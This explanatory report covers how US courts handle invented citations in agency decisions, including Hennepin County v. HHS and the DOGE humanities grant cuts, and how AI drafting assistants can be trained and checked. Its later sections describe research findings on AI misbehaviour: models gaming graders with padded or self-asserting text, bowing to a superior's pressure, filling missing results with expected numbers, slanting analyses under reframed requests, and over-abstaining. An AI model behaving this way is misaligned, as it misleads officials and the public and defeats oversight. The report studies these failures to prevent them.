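When an agency cites an invented source, a judge first asks whether the agency's decision depended on it. If it did, the judge then chooses whether to cancel the decision or leave it in force while the agency tries again. An agency can win despite several false citations if its decision did not depend on them, but even one can be enough for it to lose.

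Courts developed these rules long before language models existed and have only begun to apply them to documents that a model may have helped to write. In the most relevant ruling so far, *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked new conditions on grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. He remarked on studies that seemed not to exist, but he had several other reasons for his decision.

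### The missing studies in *Hennepin County*

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), three-quarters of the grant money must go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones. Congress provided $101 million for 2026, plus a separate $35 million for abstinence-only education.

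In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how the body works when it is healthy. Three days later HHS terminated existing grants (53 of 67, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026)). Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two nonprofit organisations sued.

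In a declaration filed with the plaintiffs' motion, Kate Talmor reported that five of the seven articles cited in the notices "could not be found as cited". Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three were not in the journals the notices named, but their titles resembled those of articles in different journals. If those three citations still clearly identified real articles, HHS only got the details wrong; otherwise, they were fabricated too.

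Judge Christopher Cooper wrote on 19 August that the notices referred to studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims they were cited for. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) covered the ruling under a headline saying that the judge "finds HHS used fake sources", which overstates what he wrote.

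The judge's remark about the citations is one sentence in about ten pages on whether the policy was arbitrary. It supported his view that HHS had little evidence for requiring body literacy. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching it, and the plaintiffs offered evidence that no existing curriculum both centred on it and met the other new conditions. A programme has to have been run before it can be replicated, so the requirement would probably have failed for the replication grants even if all seven citations had been accurate.

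The judge also found other likely faults in the policy:

- HHS banned content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors but did not define the term. Hennepin County could only guess why it had lost its grant.
- It gave no reason for requiring abstinence-only teaching from everyone, despite unrebutted evidence that such teaching is generally ineffective.
- It did not consider how a programme could prevent teenage pregnancy without discussing sex.
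- It wanted teenagers to hear about the health risks of contraception, but had apparently ignored evidence against one of the risks it named, later infertility.
- It cut the length of grants from five years to two and gave bonus points to first-time applicants without acknowledging that it was changing its approach, as *Fox* requires.

Parts of the policy also seemed to conflict with the statute, but the judge did not need to decide that.

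### Why the lawyers could not soften the policy

HHS barely defended the policy in writing, arguing that a full discussion was impossible in an emergency proceeding. At the hearing, its lawyer described the policy as milder than it looked, telling the judge that not every programme would have to address abstinence or body literacy and that teachers could discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way.

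Judge Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, "but they were proposed by counsel, not the agency". The notices required grant recipients to promote both abstinence and body literacy. HHS also defined age-appropriate teaching as teaching that does not normalise teenage sex, so counsel's exception had no basis in the documents. He applied the rule from *Chenery* and rejected the qualifications as a post hoc rationalisation.

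The same rule would limit a lawyer defending an invented citation. She could point to another study in the agency's files that supports the same claim, but the court would want evidence that the agency had relied on that study when it issued the notices.

### A temporary ruling

The judge issued a preliminary injunction, which protects plaintiffs while a lawsuit continues. The plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win, that they faced harm that a later ruling could not repair, and that the balance of interests favoured them. The judge relied on their sworn statements rather than a complete administrative record, so HHS could still produce the missing articles. If the articles exist, providing copies would refute a charge of fabrication far more easily than an agency can answer most charges of bad reasoning.

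The accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until a final ruling. But Cooper refused to restore the cancelled grants because he was unsure whether he had the power to decide that request. A demand for grant money may count as a contract claim, which only the Court of Federal Claims can hear.

The plaintiffs then asked the court on 2 September to hold the unspent funds, according to Georgetown Law's case tracker. The tracker's list of major filings runs to 16 September and includes no appeal. Later that month HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). In October the county's lawyers alleged that the government had since awarded funds illegally, in unusual haste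 and out of public view, to a contractor with links to Trump (Fitzgerald, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*, 2026).

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

AI played a larger and better-documented part in the termination of the humanities grants, which Judge Colleen McMahon ruled unlawful in May 2026. According to the Miami Herald, a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. CBS News reported that DOGE staff also acknowledged that they had not examined any of the grant applications.

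The Authors Guild (2026) reports that the plaintiffs won on three claims. The first was that Congress had given DOGE no power to terminate the grants. Judge McMahon found it undisputed that DOGE, and not anyone at the National Endowment for the Humanities, had caused the terminations. The other two were that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. None of the three claims was that an agency may not use a chatbot.

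ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a law firm summary, describes AI tools that marked grants as DEI-related because of words such as "history" and "culture". The judge found that the government then cancelled those grants for their perceived viewpoint or subject. She called this a "textbook example" of viewpoint discrimination and did not accept the AI-assisted process as a justification. The terminations would presumably have been just as unconstitutional if a person had selected the grants on the same grounds.

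Her injunction is permanent, unlike the one in *Hennepin County*. The government must rescind its termination letters, but Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the order did not require the government to pay the money immediately.

Neither case shows what happens to an otherwise sound decision with one bad citation. HHS's decision had many other problems, and the humanities terminations would have been unlawful even with perfect sources. For that more ordinary situation, the best guide is the older law on agency mistakes.

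### When is a mistake harmless?

Section 706 of the APA refers to the harm requirement as "the rule of prejudicial error". In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that the person challenging the agency normally has to show that the error was harmful. This burden is not supposed to be heavy, and the circumstances often make the harm obvious.

Excusing an agency's error as harmless can conflict with *Chenery*. A judge who concludes that the agency would have made the same decision without the invented study comes close to making the decision herself. The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured e-cigarettes that their marketing plans would be important, and then rejected their applications without considering the plans. An appeals court held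 that such an error could almost never be harmless. The Supreme Court thought this rule was too strict and told the appeals court to reconsider, but it did not set out a complete test.

Judges find the question easier when the agency gave several independent reasons. In *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003), the D.C. Circuit said it will uphold such a decision if any one of the reasons is valid, unless the challenger shows that the agency would not have acted on that reason alone. The rule works only if the reasons are independent. If an agency approves a road because it is safe and cheap, each reason may have been sufficient on its own, or the agency may have accepted a modest safety record because the price was low.

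Agencies can remove the doubt by writing that each reason would have been enough on its own. Lawyers like this sentence, and a language model trained on thousands of rules may well add it to a draft without being asked. The sentence protects the decision only if it is true. If the official never considered whether the second reason was enough, the sentence misstates how she decided, although a court would rarely discover this.

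### Cancelling the decision or leaving it in place

When a court finds a harmful error, it usually sends the matter back to the agency (a remand). It normally also cancels the decision (vacatur), but it can leave the decision in force during the remand. Courts usually choose between these options using the test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to recover its costs through fees on the businesses it regulated. It exempted nonprofit educational institutions, partly because they could not easily pass the fees on to anyone. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, argued that foreign competition kept it from passing the fees on too. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Commission had not properly explained why it treated them differently, but left the fees in place. The court reasoned that the Commission might well be able to explain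 its decision, and that cancelling the fees would force it to refund money it might never recover.

The court weighed two things that judges still consider: how serious the fault is, including how much doubt it raises about whether the agency chose correctly, and how disruptive it would be to cancel a decision that the agency may later restore. An incorrect journal title raises little doubt, but a fabricated study raises a lot if nothing else supports the claim, because nobody knows whether real evidence would point the same way. A court can cancel the permit for an unbuilt road with little disruption, but cancelling a pollution limit that factories have spent two years preparing for could cause serious problems.

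Remand without vacatur leaves the agency's rule in force, sometimes for years, and gives the agency little reason to hurry. Some judges think the practice is unlawful, because under section 706 a court "shall" set aside arbitrary action.

A preliminary injunction raises a similar question about disruption, and Judge Cooper thought the one in *Hennepin County* would do HHS little harm. HHS had waited most of a year before issuing the new notices, and it could still reissue them under its earlier guidelines and award the money.

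### Explaining the old decision or making a new one

After a remand, the agency can either explain more fully the reasons it had when it first acted or make a new decision with new reasons. The Supreme Court described these options in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020).

Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had been brought to the United States as children. The department announced the end of the programme in 2017. A district judge found its explanation inadequate and gave it 90 days to provide a better one. A new secretary then wrote a memo defending the original decision, partly with reasons that her predecessor had not given. The Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons.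 It held that because she had kept the old decision instead of making a new one, she could only elaborate on the original reasons. Five justices found those reasons inadequate.

A fabricated citation often rules out the first option, because an agency cannot explain more fully what it learned from a study that does not exist. It can still give a fuller explanation if an employee read a real study and a model garbled the reference, particularly if the study is in the record and the employee's notes show that she used it. Otherwise the agency needs real evidence and a new decision. For a rule, that generally means another round of public comment, which could delay the agency by a year.

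A new decision does not help an agency that repeats its mistakes. HHS had already lost a case over a 2025 notice that set some of the same conditions for teen pregnancy prevention grants. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025) quotes Judge Beryl Howell's view that HHS had "contrived" the conditions "out of thin air". HHS was free to try again, but Judge Cooper concluded that its 2026 notices repackaged the conditions Howell had cancelled and added more.

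### The same false citation in three places

Suppose a statute lets an agency license a dam only if it finds that migrating salmon can get past the dam. The agency grants a license, and its written decision cites a 2019 study that does not exist. What a court does depends on what the agency used the study for.

| What the study supports | Is the error harmful? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
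| The finding that salmon can pass, with no other evidence | Yes | Vacatur, unless cancelling the licence would be very disruptive |
| The same finding, along with two real surveys | It depends on how the agency used the surveys | The licence stands, or the agency has to reconsider |
| A remark about the history of fishing on the river | No | The licence stands |

In the first case, the agency has not made the finding the statute requires in a way a court could uphold. It would need a real study, which might show that salmon cannot pass. If the dam already supplies a town with electricity, a court might let it operate while the agency does the study.

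The second case is the hardest. If both surveys found that more than 90% of salmon got past similar dams, and the agency treated each as convincing, the invented 2019 study added nothing. But suppose one survey found 90% and the other 40%, and the agency wrote that the 2019 study "resolves the conflict". The decision then depended on the invented study, even though its other two sources were real. The agency might have had another good reason to prefer the first survey, such as a closer match in dam design, but the agency itself would have to give that reason in a new decision.

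An error in background material is harmless on its own. Ten such errors would suggest that nobody had read the document carefully, which might make a judge less willing to trust the parts that matter. They would not necessarily entitle the challenger to question officials, because *Overton Park* requires a strong showing of bad faith, and carelessness is not bad faith.

An agency has a better chance with a real study that does not quite support the claim. If the 2019 study existed but covered trout, the agency could argue that trout and salmon swim similarly. A court would probably accept that argument if the agency had explained the comparison in its decision. If the decision attributed the result to salmon, the comparison would be a new reason from the agency's lawyers.

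### Does NEPA deference protect an invented source?

Courts have given environmental reviews more deference since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the board had not studied closely enough how the railway would increase drilling at one end and refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them.

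His opinion strengthened the agency's position in two ways. Courts must accept an agency's choices about which effects and alternatives to study, and in how much detail, if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". And even if an impact statement is flawed, a court need not cancel the project, at least if there is no reason to think the agency might reject it after fixing the flaw. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, criticises the decision for treating NEPA as an obstacle to construction rather than as a way to reveal risks.

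The first kind of deference should not cover invented evidence. An agency may reasonably decide to give frogs two pages instead of twenty, but whether a survey of frogs exists is a question of fact, not of choice or expertise. NEPA also requires reliable data. Xuereb quotes an older principle from *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), under which courts assume that agencies have used their discretion properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a missing survey is such evidence.

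The second kind could still save the project. NEPA never requires an agency to reject a damaging project, so the agency can nearly always say it would have approved the railway or the mine anyway. A challenger could prove that a frog survey was invented and still lose, because nobody can show that a real survey would have changed the decision. *Seven County* did not involve invented evidence, so courts could limit this principle to honest but incomplete reviews. They would have good reason to, since readers can at least see when a review leaves out a topic, while a fabricated survey leads officials and the public to believe that someone has checked.

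False citations may do more legal damage in an environmental assessment than in a full impact statement. An agency can skip the impact statement only if its assessment finds no significant effects, and an invented survey could be the only support for that finding, as in the first case of the dam. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren 2025) reports that more than half of the NEPA lawsuits against the Forest Service have alleged that it wrongly skipped an assessment or an impact statement.

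Saren, a doctoral candidate in law at Emory University, expects courts to be stricter with AI-generated impact statements, partly because of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. But that decision is about legal questions, so it would matter much more if a model drafted the agency's reading of the statute than if it invented a wildlife survey. On facts and on the depth of a review, *Seven County* supports deference to agencies.

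Saren also proposes that courts review the technical reliability of AI output with the *Daubert* test, which trial judges use to screen expert witnesses by asking, for example, whether the expert's method has been tested, what its error rate is, and whether other experts accept it. These questions suit a model that predicts how smoke will spread. They are less useful for a drafted paragraph, because a model's average error rate does not show whether a particular citation is real, and anyone can check that by looking it up. Courts may also lack the power to impose the test. Xuereb recounts that in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court rebuked the D.C. Circuit for adding its own procedures to those in the statutes.

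Saren writes that an AI-assisted review is especially vulnerable if readers cannot trace its rationale, and that its length will not protect it. This is Saren's strongest point and the one that depends least on new law, since it holds under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test. After *Seven County*, an agency can more easily defend a short discussion of a minor effect, so it has less reason to let a model pad the discussion with sources that nobody has read.

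## How can a drafting assistant be trained to follow the record?

Developers can confine a model to the administrative record, train it on past reviews or experts' choices, or reward it for drafts that a grader finds complete and well supported. The reward method has the best published results, but a model can learn to satisfy the grader with drafts that don't follow the record. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine and auditing.

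### Closing the record

The simplest method needs no training. Software gives the model only the documents in the record and turns off web search. To stop fabricated citations, it rejects any that lack the number of a document in the record. It can also check that quoted words appear in the source.

None of this checks whether the source supports the claim, so the model can still cite a real survey for a figure it got elsewhere. Naboulsi finds the errors of older commercial legal research tools more troubling than the higher error rates of models without a database, because the research tools searched real cases and were supposed to prevent such errors.

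A closed record also lacks any evidence the agency never collected. If the file has no bat survey, the model may draft the analysis without mentioning the gap unless it has learned to report it.

### Imitating past reviews

In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on examples of the work they want. For an environmental review, each example could pair an instruction and reference documents with the section an agency published. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's collection of past NEPA documents could supply many examples, and the model would learn the usual format, vocabulary and order of topics.

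A model trained to imitate past reviews would also learn their faults, because this training rewards closeness to the published text, whatever its quality. Past reviews contain plenty of boilerplate. Some of the published sections in the drafting test were flawed, and courts have rejected some past reviews for overlooking an important effect or alternative. Imitating such a review gives the model no way to detect what is missing. Developers could remove the reviews that lost in court, but most reviews are never litigated, so those that remain are not necessarily sound.

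Fine-tuning can also teach a model to state facts without a source. An impact statement contains many details about one place, such as the size of a particular marsh. If developers train a model on the statement without its reference documents, they train it to state figures that its input does not contain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination.

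Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers. The model wrote ten answers to each question, and they trained it on the one with the largest share of claims that a web search supported. That share rose from 45.0% to 55.9% on average, partly because the model wrote less, and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

### Learning from experts' choices

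An expert can choose the better of two drafts much faster than she can write a perfect one. Preference training uses these choices to make a model more likely to write like the drafts experts prefer. It can teach judgments that are hard to put into rules, such as how much space a minor effect deserves.

But the model learns only from what the expert notices. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, using no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of models that had been through the later stages of training 86% of the time, and further tests showed that it was rewarding the number of citations. A biologist who has to compare 40 pairs of drafts in a morning might also favor the drafts with more citations.

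Using fact-checks to choose a model's training answers improves accuracy but can make its answers worse in other ways. When Chen and colleagues had an automatic fact-checker choose the preferred answers for training, the share of supported claims reached 67.8%, but a separate model judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Tuning instructions with a few expert ratings

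Expert time is expensive, so Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, tried to get more use out of a few ratings. They built CommentNEPA, the laboratory's tool for public comments, and tuned the model's prompts (its written instructions) rather than the model itself.

The tool summarises each letter, extracts concerns with supporting quotes, sorts the concerns into topics, and summarises each topic. Ordinary code controls the order of these steps. Each step has its own collection of prompts, which a language model writes, and the system chooses among them by past performance:

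probability of choosing a prompt ∝ exp(−β × its average loss)

A prompt whose outputs get poor ratings has a high loss, so the system uses it less. The number β controls how strongly the system favours prompts with low loss, and the system always has some chance of trying a new one.

Experts rate only a few outputs, and a "critic" (another use of the model) rates the rest. The critic's prompts also compete, and each one's loss is the squared difference between its rating and the expert's. If an expert rates a summary 4 out of 10, a critic prompt that rated it 9 has a loss of 25, and one that rated it 5 has a loss of 1. Over time, the critic should rate outputs more as the experts would. The system also records every prompt, input and output, so staff can trace a summary back to the letters it was based on.

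Raab and colleagues tested the tool on 1,616 letters about four projects, including a solar energy plan for western public lands. Experts had marked passages in these letters as substantive during the actual reviews. The tool quoted only 23.1% of the sentences in those passages, though 73.7% of the sentences it quoted came from them. It found about half the topics experts had assigned to each letter.

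The 23.1% partly reflects a difference in method. Some experts mark long passages to preserve context, while the tool picks the few sentences that best express each concern. But the share fell as letters got longer, and Raab and colleagues accept that the tool may be losing critical information. An agency would also expect to find detailed technical objections in long letters.

The test used no expert feedback, so it does not show whether expert ratings improve the tool. The paper demonstrates learning only on a toy task, counting words that contain rare letters. Ratings also cannot reflect omissions when the expert reads the summary but not the letter, and the critic will learn to overlook the same omissions.

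### Rewarding support and coverage

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts for the same instruction, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write like the higher-scoring ones. The grader is usually a language model, because no expert could read so many drafts.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for citations. The grader checks what share of the citation numbers match real passages, whether each cited passage is relevant, and whether it supports the claim fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0, so the model cannot raise its score by leaving citations out.

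A drafting assistant seems to need a separate reward for its citations. In *MCite-RL* (2026), a model rewarded only for its answers improved its citations slightly, but that improvement levelled off early. The training set does not have to be large. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small model to find the right source for a passage with only 350 examples. It counted a source as right if the passage's original author had cited it. That test would be risky with past impact statements because some of their citations are poor.

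Rewarding a model only for citations that support their claims would teach it to omit material points. Suppose the record on a proposed quarry raises ten material points, and the model writes three drafts with 20 citations each. Draft A covers only five points, with four citations for each, and all 20 support their claims. Drafts B and C cover all ten points, with two citations for each, but one citation in draft B and six in draft C don't support their claims. Draft A would earn the highest reward.

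| Draft | Support rate | Coverage | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

If the reward counts only support, draft A scores higher, and over many rounds the model would learn to avoid any point that is hard to cite. With equal weights, draft B scores higher. B is the better draft to give a reviewer, because one bad citation is easier to find than five missing points.

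Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they used reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only accuracy, the share of supported claims rose by 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail reduced this to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model that could write little about an immigration lawyer listed facts about immigration law instead. When they rewarded accuracy and relevance together, the judge preferred 54.4% of the answers, and the share of supported claims was still 23.1 points higher than at the start.

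Equal weights still let draft C, with its six bad citations, beat draft A. When a reward adds up scores, a model can make up for a serious fault with easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the damage this can do in medicine, where training on a sum of criteria raised a model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

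The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if all criteria in a group are met. This raised the doctors' score to 36.8 without reducing coverage, though the untrained model still did better on that measure. For the quarry, the grader could count a point as covered only if all its citations support it. If C's six bad citations concern six different points, its coverage drops to 0.40 and its total to 1.10. B's total drops only to 1.85, so the ranking becomes B, A, C.

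### Rewarding an admitted gap

If the quarry record contains no bat survey, the assistant should report that in the draft. But a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else penalizes admitting the gap as much as inventing a survey. *TruthRL* (2025) found that this kind of reward quickly drove a model's admissions of ignorance to nearly zero. Scoring those admissions 0 instead of −1 kept them at a meaningful level. *TIAR* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that this change reduced hallucinations by 19.1%.

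Giving "I don't know" a fixed score between those for right and wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. On a hard question, every attempted answer may be wrong, so "I don't know" gets the best score. *KARL* (2026) found that a model could start abstaining too much early in training and never recover. Once all its answers to a question are "I don't know", they all get the same score, so training has no better or worse answers to learn from.

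*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for abstaining when the model is unlikely to know the answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recommends rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately. A simple reward for abstaining can also work if it is moderate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that such rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

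Developers could train a drafting assistant on records with deliberate gaps. For example, they could remove the only bat survey from an old record and ask the assistant to draft the wildlife section. The right response is to report that the survey is missing. They would also give the assistant a copy with the survey left in, where the right response is to use it. A model that reported gaps everywhere would fail on this second copy.

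### How a model can satisfy the grader

Training teaches a model whatever raises its score, even if the developers wanted something else. Researchers call this reward hacking. A vague sentence such as "the river supports a variety of wildlife" easily earns credit for support because almost any survey will back it up. If draft B gained 80 such sentences, each with a citation, its support rate would rise from 19/20 to 99/100 even though the unsupported claim was still there.

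Coverage can be gamed in the same way. The sentence "Commenters raised concerns about groundwater, which the agency carefully considered" mentions the concerns but does not answer them. A careless grader would give it credit, although a court would not accept it as a response to a significant comment.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often graders make such mistakes. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the criteria that the grader newly credited during training. With the weak grader, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, about a third of the wrong credits went to answers that contained only one of two required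 elements, and another fifth went to answers that merely touched on the right topic.

A stronger grader does not solve the problem if the list of criteria is incomplete. In the medical test with the strong grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges who saw no criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. An agency that turned its list of material points directly into a reward would create the same imbalance.

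Some models just assert that their answer meets the criteria. In an agency's draft, this might be the sentence "this analysis takes a hard look at all relevant effects". *OPD Before RL* (2026) counters this by requiring the grader to quote the text that earns each point, and removing the credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading.

Developers can also check for gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly has a second, stronger grader from a different model family score the same answers. If the training grader's scores diverge from the second grader's, the model is probably learning to game the training grader. Both graders could miss the same errors, so an agency would also want a few experts to check some drafts against the whole record.

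### When the official has already decided

An official who has already made a decision may ask the assistant for reasons to support it. Language models tend to agree with their users, a behavior called sycophancy. A common explanation is that the people who rate answers in training reward agreement, though *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes this.

The best current models resist some kinds of pressure well. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models estimate company accounts for an auditor, such as the amount to set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then disagreed with the estimate without offering evidence. The six GPT-6 and Claude models never lowered a well-supported estimate when the client asked, and lowered one in only 10 of 538 trials when the auditor's superior or a colleague asked. They were more willing to raise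 an estimate to a more cautious figure, and did so in 25% of trials when the superior asked.

An agency official is more like the superior in the experiment than the client. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lowered the estimate at the superior's request, one in 38 of 38 trials and the other in 43 of 48. Agencies may want such models to save money or keep files private. The pressure was also mild, a single message that named no figure.

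Models can give in even when no one openly disagrees with them. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the tasks were impossible because something was missing.

| Agent had | Claude Code reported the problem | Codex reported the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
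| Only the data and code | 100% | 100% |
| The published paper as well | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The paper and an instruction to choose results close to it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed to report the problem, they tended to fill the gap with numbers from the paper. Ten tasks are too few for precise comparisons, but seeing the expected answer was enough to cause such failures in Claude Code. A draft decision in the agency's folder could have the same effect, even if the official never asks the assistant to reach that result.

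The wording of a request also affects whether an assistant complies. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents refused to produce statistically significant results on request, calling it misconduct, but searched for such results when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. An official who asks for "the most defensible analysis" may therefore get a slanted analysis that the assistant would have refused to write if asked bluntly.

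A model's prior beliefs can also affect its analysis. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical medical data under different labels. The agents were more likely to conclude that the exposure caused throat cancer when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled COVID-19 vaccination, in line with their prior beliefs. Giving the agents fewer choices in the analysis reduced the effect but did not remove it.

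A good assistant would draft the strongest case that the record supports and tell the official what the record lacks, without inventing anything to fill the gap. Suppose the official has decided to approve a quarry and wants a finding that it will not significantly affect groundwater. The record has stable readings from two wells and an engineering plan that keeps the pit above the water table, so the assistant bases the argument on those. It then tells her that both wells were measured only in the wet season, and that the county hydrologist has predicted in writing that water levels in nearby wells will drop each summer.

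The draft has to answer the hydrologist. If the record contains no answer, the assistant should leave that passage unfinished and explain what evidence would complete it. It should not make up a dry-season reading or write that staff weighed the letter when they did not.

Developers could train this behaviour with pairs of requests about the same record, one for reasons to approve the quarry and the other for reasons to reject it. The arguments should differ, but both responses should disclose the same important facts and gaps. Some records should be too weak to support the requested decision, so that the best response is a short note saying so.

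### Is advocacy a problem?

One objection is that agency lawyers routinely and lawfully argue from the record for a chosen policy, and the Supreme Court accepted the practice even in the census case. An assistant that insisted on neutrality would hold officials to a stricter standard than the courts do and give the model's developer some influence over policy.

This objection is largely right, which is why the assistant in the quarry example writes the case for approval without refusing or arguing the other side. But an agency's explanation has to address the contrary evidence, which a lawyer's brief can leave to the opponent. Leaving out the hydrologist's letter would therefore weaken the agency's case as well as misrepresent the record.

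The official must also act on the reasons she signs. An assistant cannot tell whether she does, but it can mark any reasons it found that she did not mention. She can then study the evidence for each one and delete any that played no part in her decision.

The objection is weaker for environmental reviews, which must come before the decision. If the official has irrevocably approved the quarry before anyone has studied the groundwater, better drafting cannot repair the process, and the assistant should tell her that.

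## How should an AI-drafted analysis be checked before it is signed?

An agency should start with the errors that are easiest to find. Software can confirm that each source exists and compare figures between chapters. Experts have to judge whether a source supports a sentence and whether the draft leaves out important evidence. No single check is enough, because even a check that catches 90% of faulty citations will probably miss at least one in a long impact statement.

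### Seven checks on one sentence

Suppose a model drafts an environmental impact statement for a highway bypass. In one sentence, it writes that the road would fill 42 acres of wetland and cites page 14 of a 2023 survey. The table shows what each check might find.

| Check | What might be wrong | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the source exist? | The record contains no such survey | Software |
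| Is it the source named? | The document under that number is a 2013 survey by another firm | Software, with a person to settle mismatches |
| Does the cited passage support the sentence? | Page 14 gives 42 acres for a different route | Software finds the passage and an expert judges it |
| Do the numbers agree across chapters? | The chapter on water uses 24 acres | Software lists differences and an expert finds the right figure |
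| Does the draft answer contrary evidence and significant comments? | A state biologist wrote that the survey took place during a drought, and the draft does not respond | An expert, helped by search tools |
| Did the required steps happen? | The draft describes two site visits, but staff made one | The project manager, using dated records |
| Who signs for what? | Nobody has taken responsibility for the wetland chapter | The official who makes the decision |

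The expert should list the studies and objections she would expect to find before she reads the draft.

### Finding invented sources

If every citation includes the document's number in the administrative record, software can find the document by looking up that number. Academic journals have no such record, so their tools must search public databases, which is much harder. Tests of those tools show what can go wrong.

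*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on real and faulty computer science references. The simplest, which only looked up each reference's digital identifier, caught 22% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.7, without search tools, caught 91% and wrongly flagged 15%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught 91% but wrongly flagged 70%.

Even with three databases to search, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the faulty references but also flagged 48% of the real ones. It tended to reject a reference as soon as one database lacked it, although no database is complete. The best arrangement used a conventional program to settle the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a model. It caught 99% of the faulty references, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Kim and colleagues treat that result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside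 the test.

The false alarms would probably be worse for an environmental review, whose sources include county surveys and letters that no academic database lists. *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that existing checkers often fail on references that are not in a clean, standard format. Software should therefore search the record first, and a person should check anything it cannot match.

Tools already available for download have the same weakness. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that one of them checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested that tool and four others on 104 references they had verified by hand. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones. RefChecker missed only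 one faulty reference but wrongly flagged 36 good ones.

When an automated check flags a citation as invented, someone should look for the source before deleting the citation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that a second model with web search reviewed 75 references flagged this way and found that eight were real.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) found that its tool caught invented references mainly because the listed authors did not match any real paper with that title. The few it missed each resembled one real paper in both title and authors, so someone has to open the cited document to catch those.

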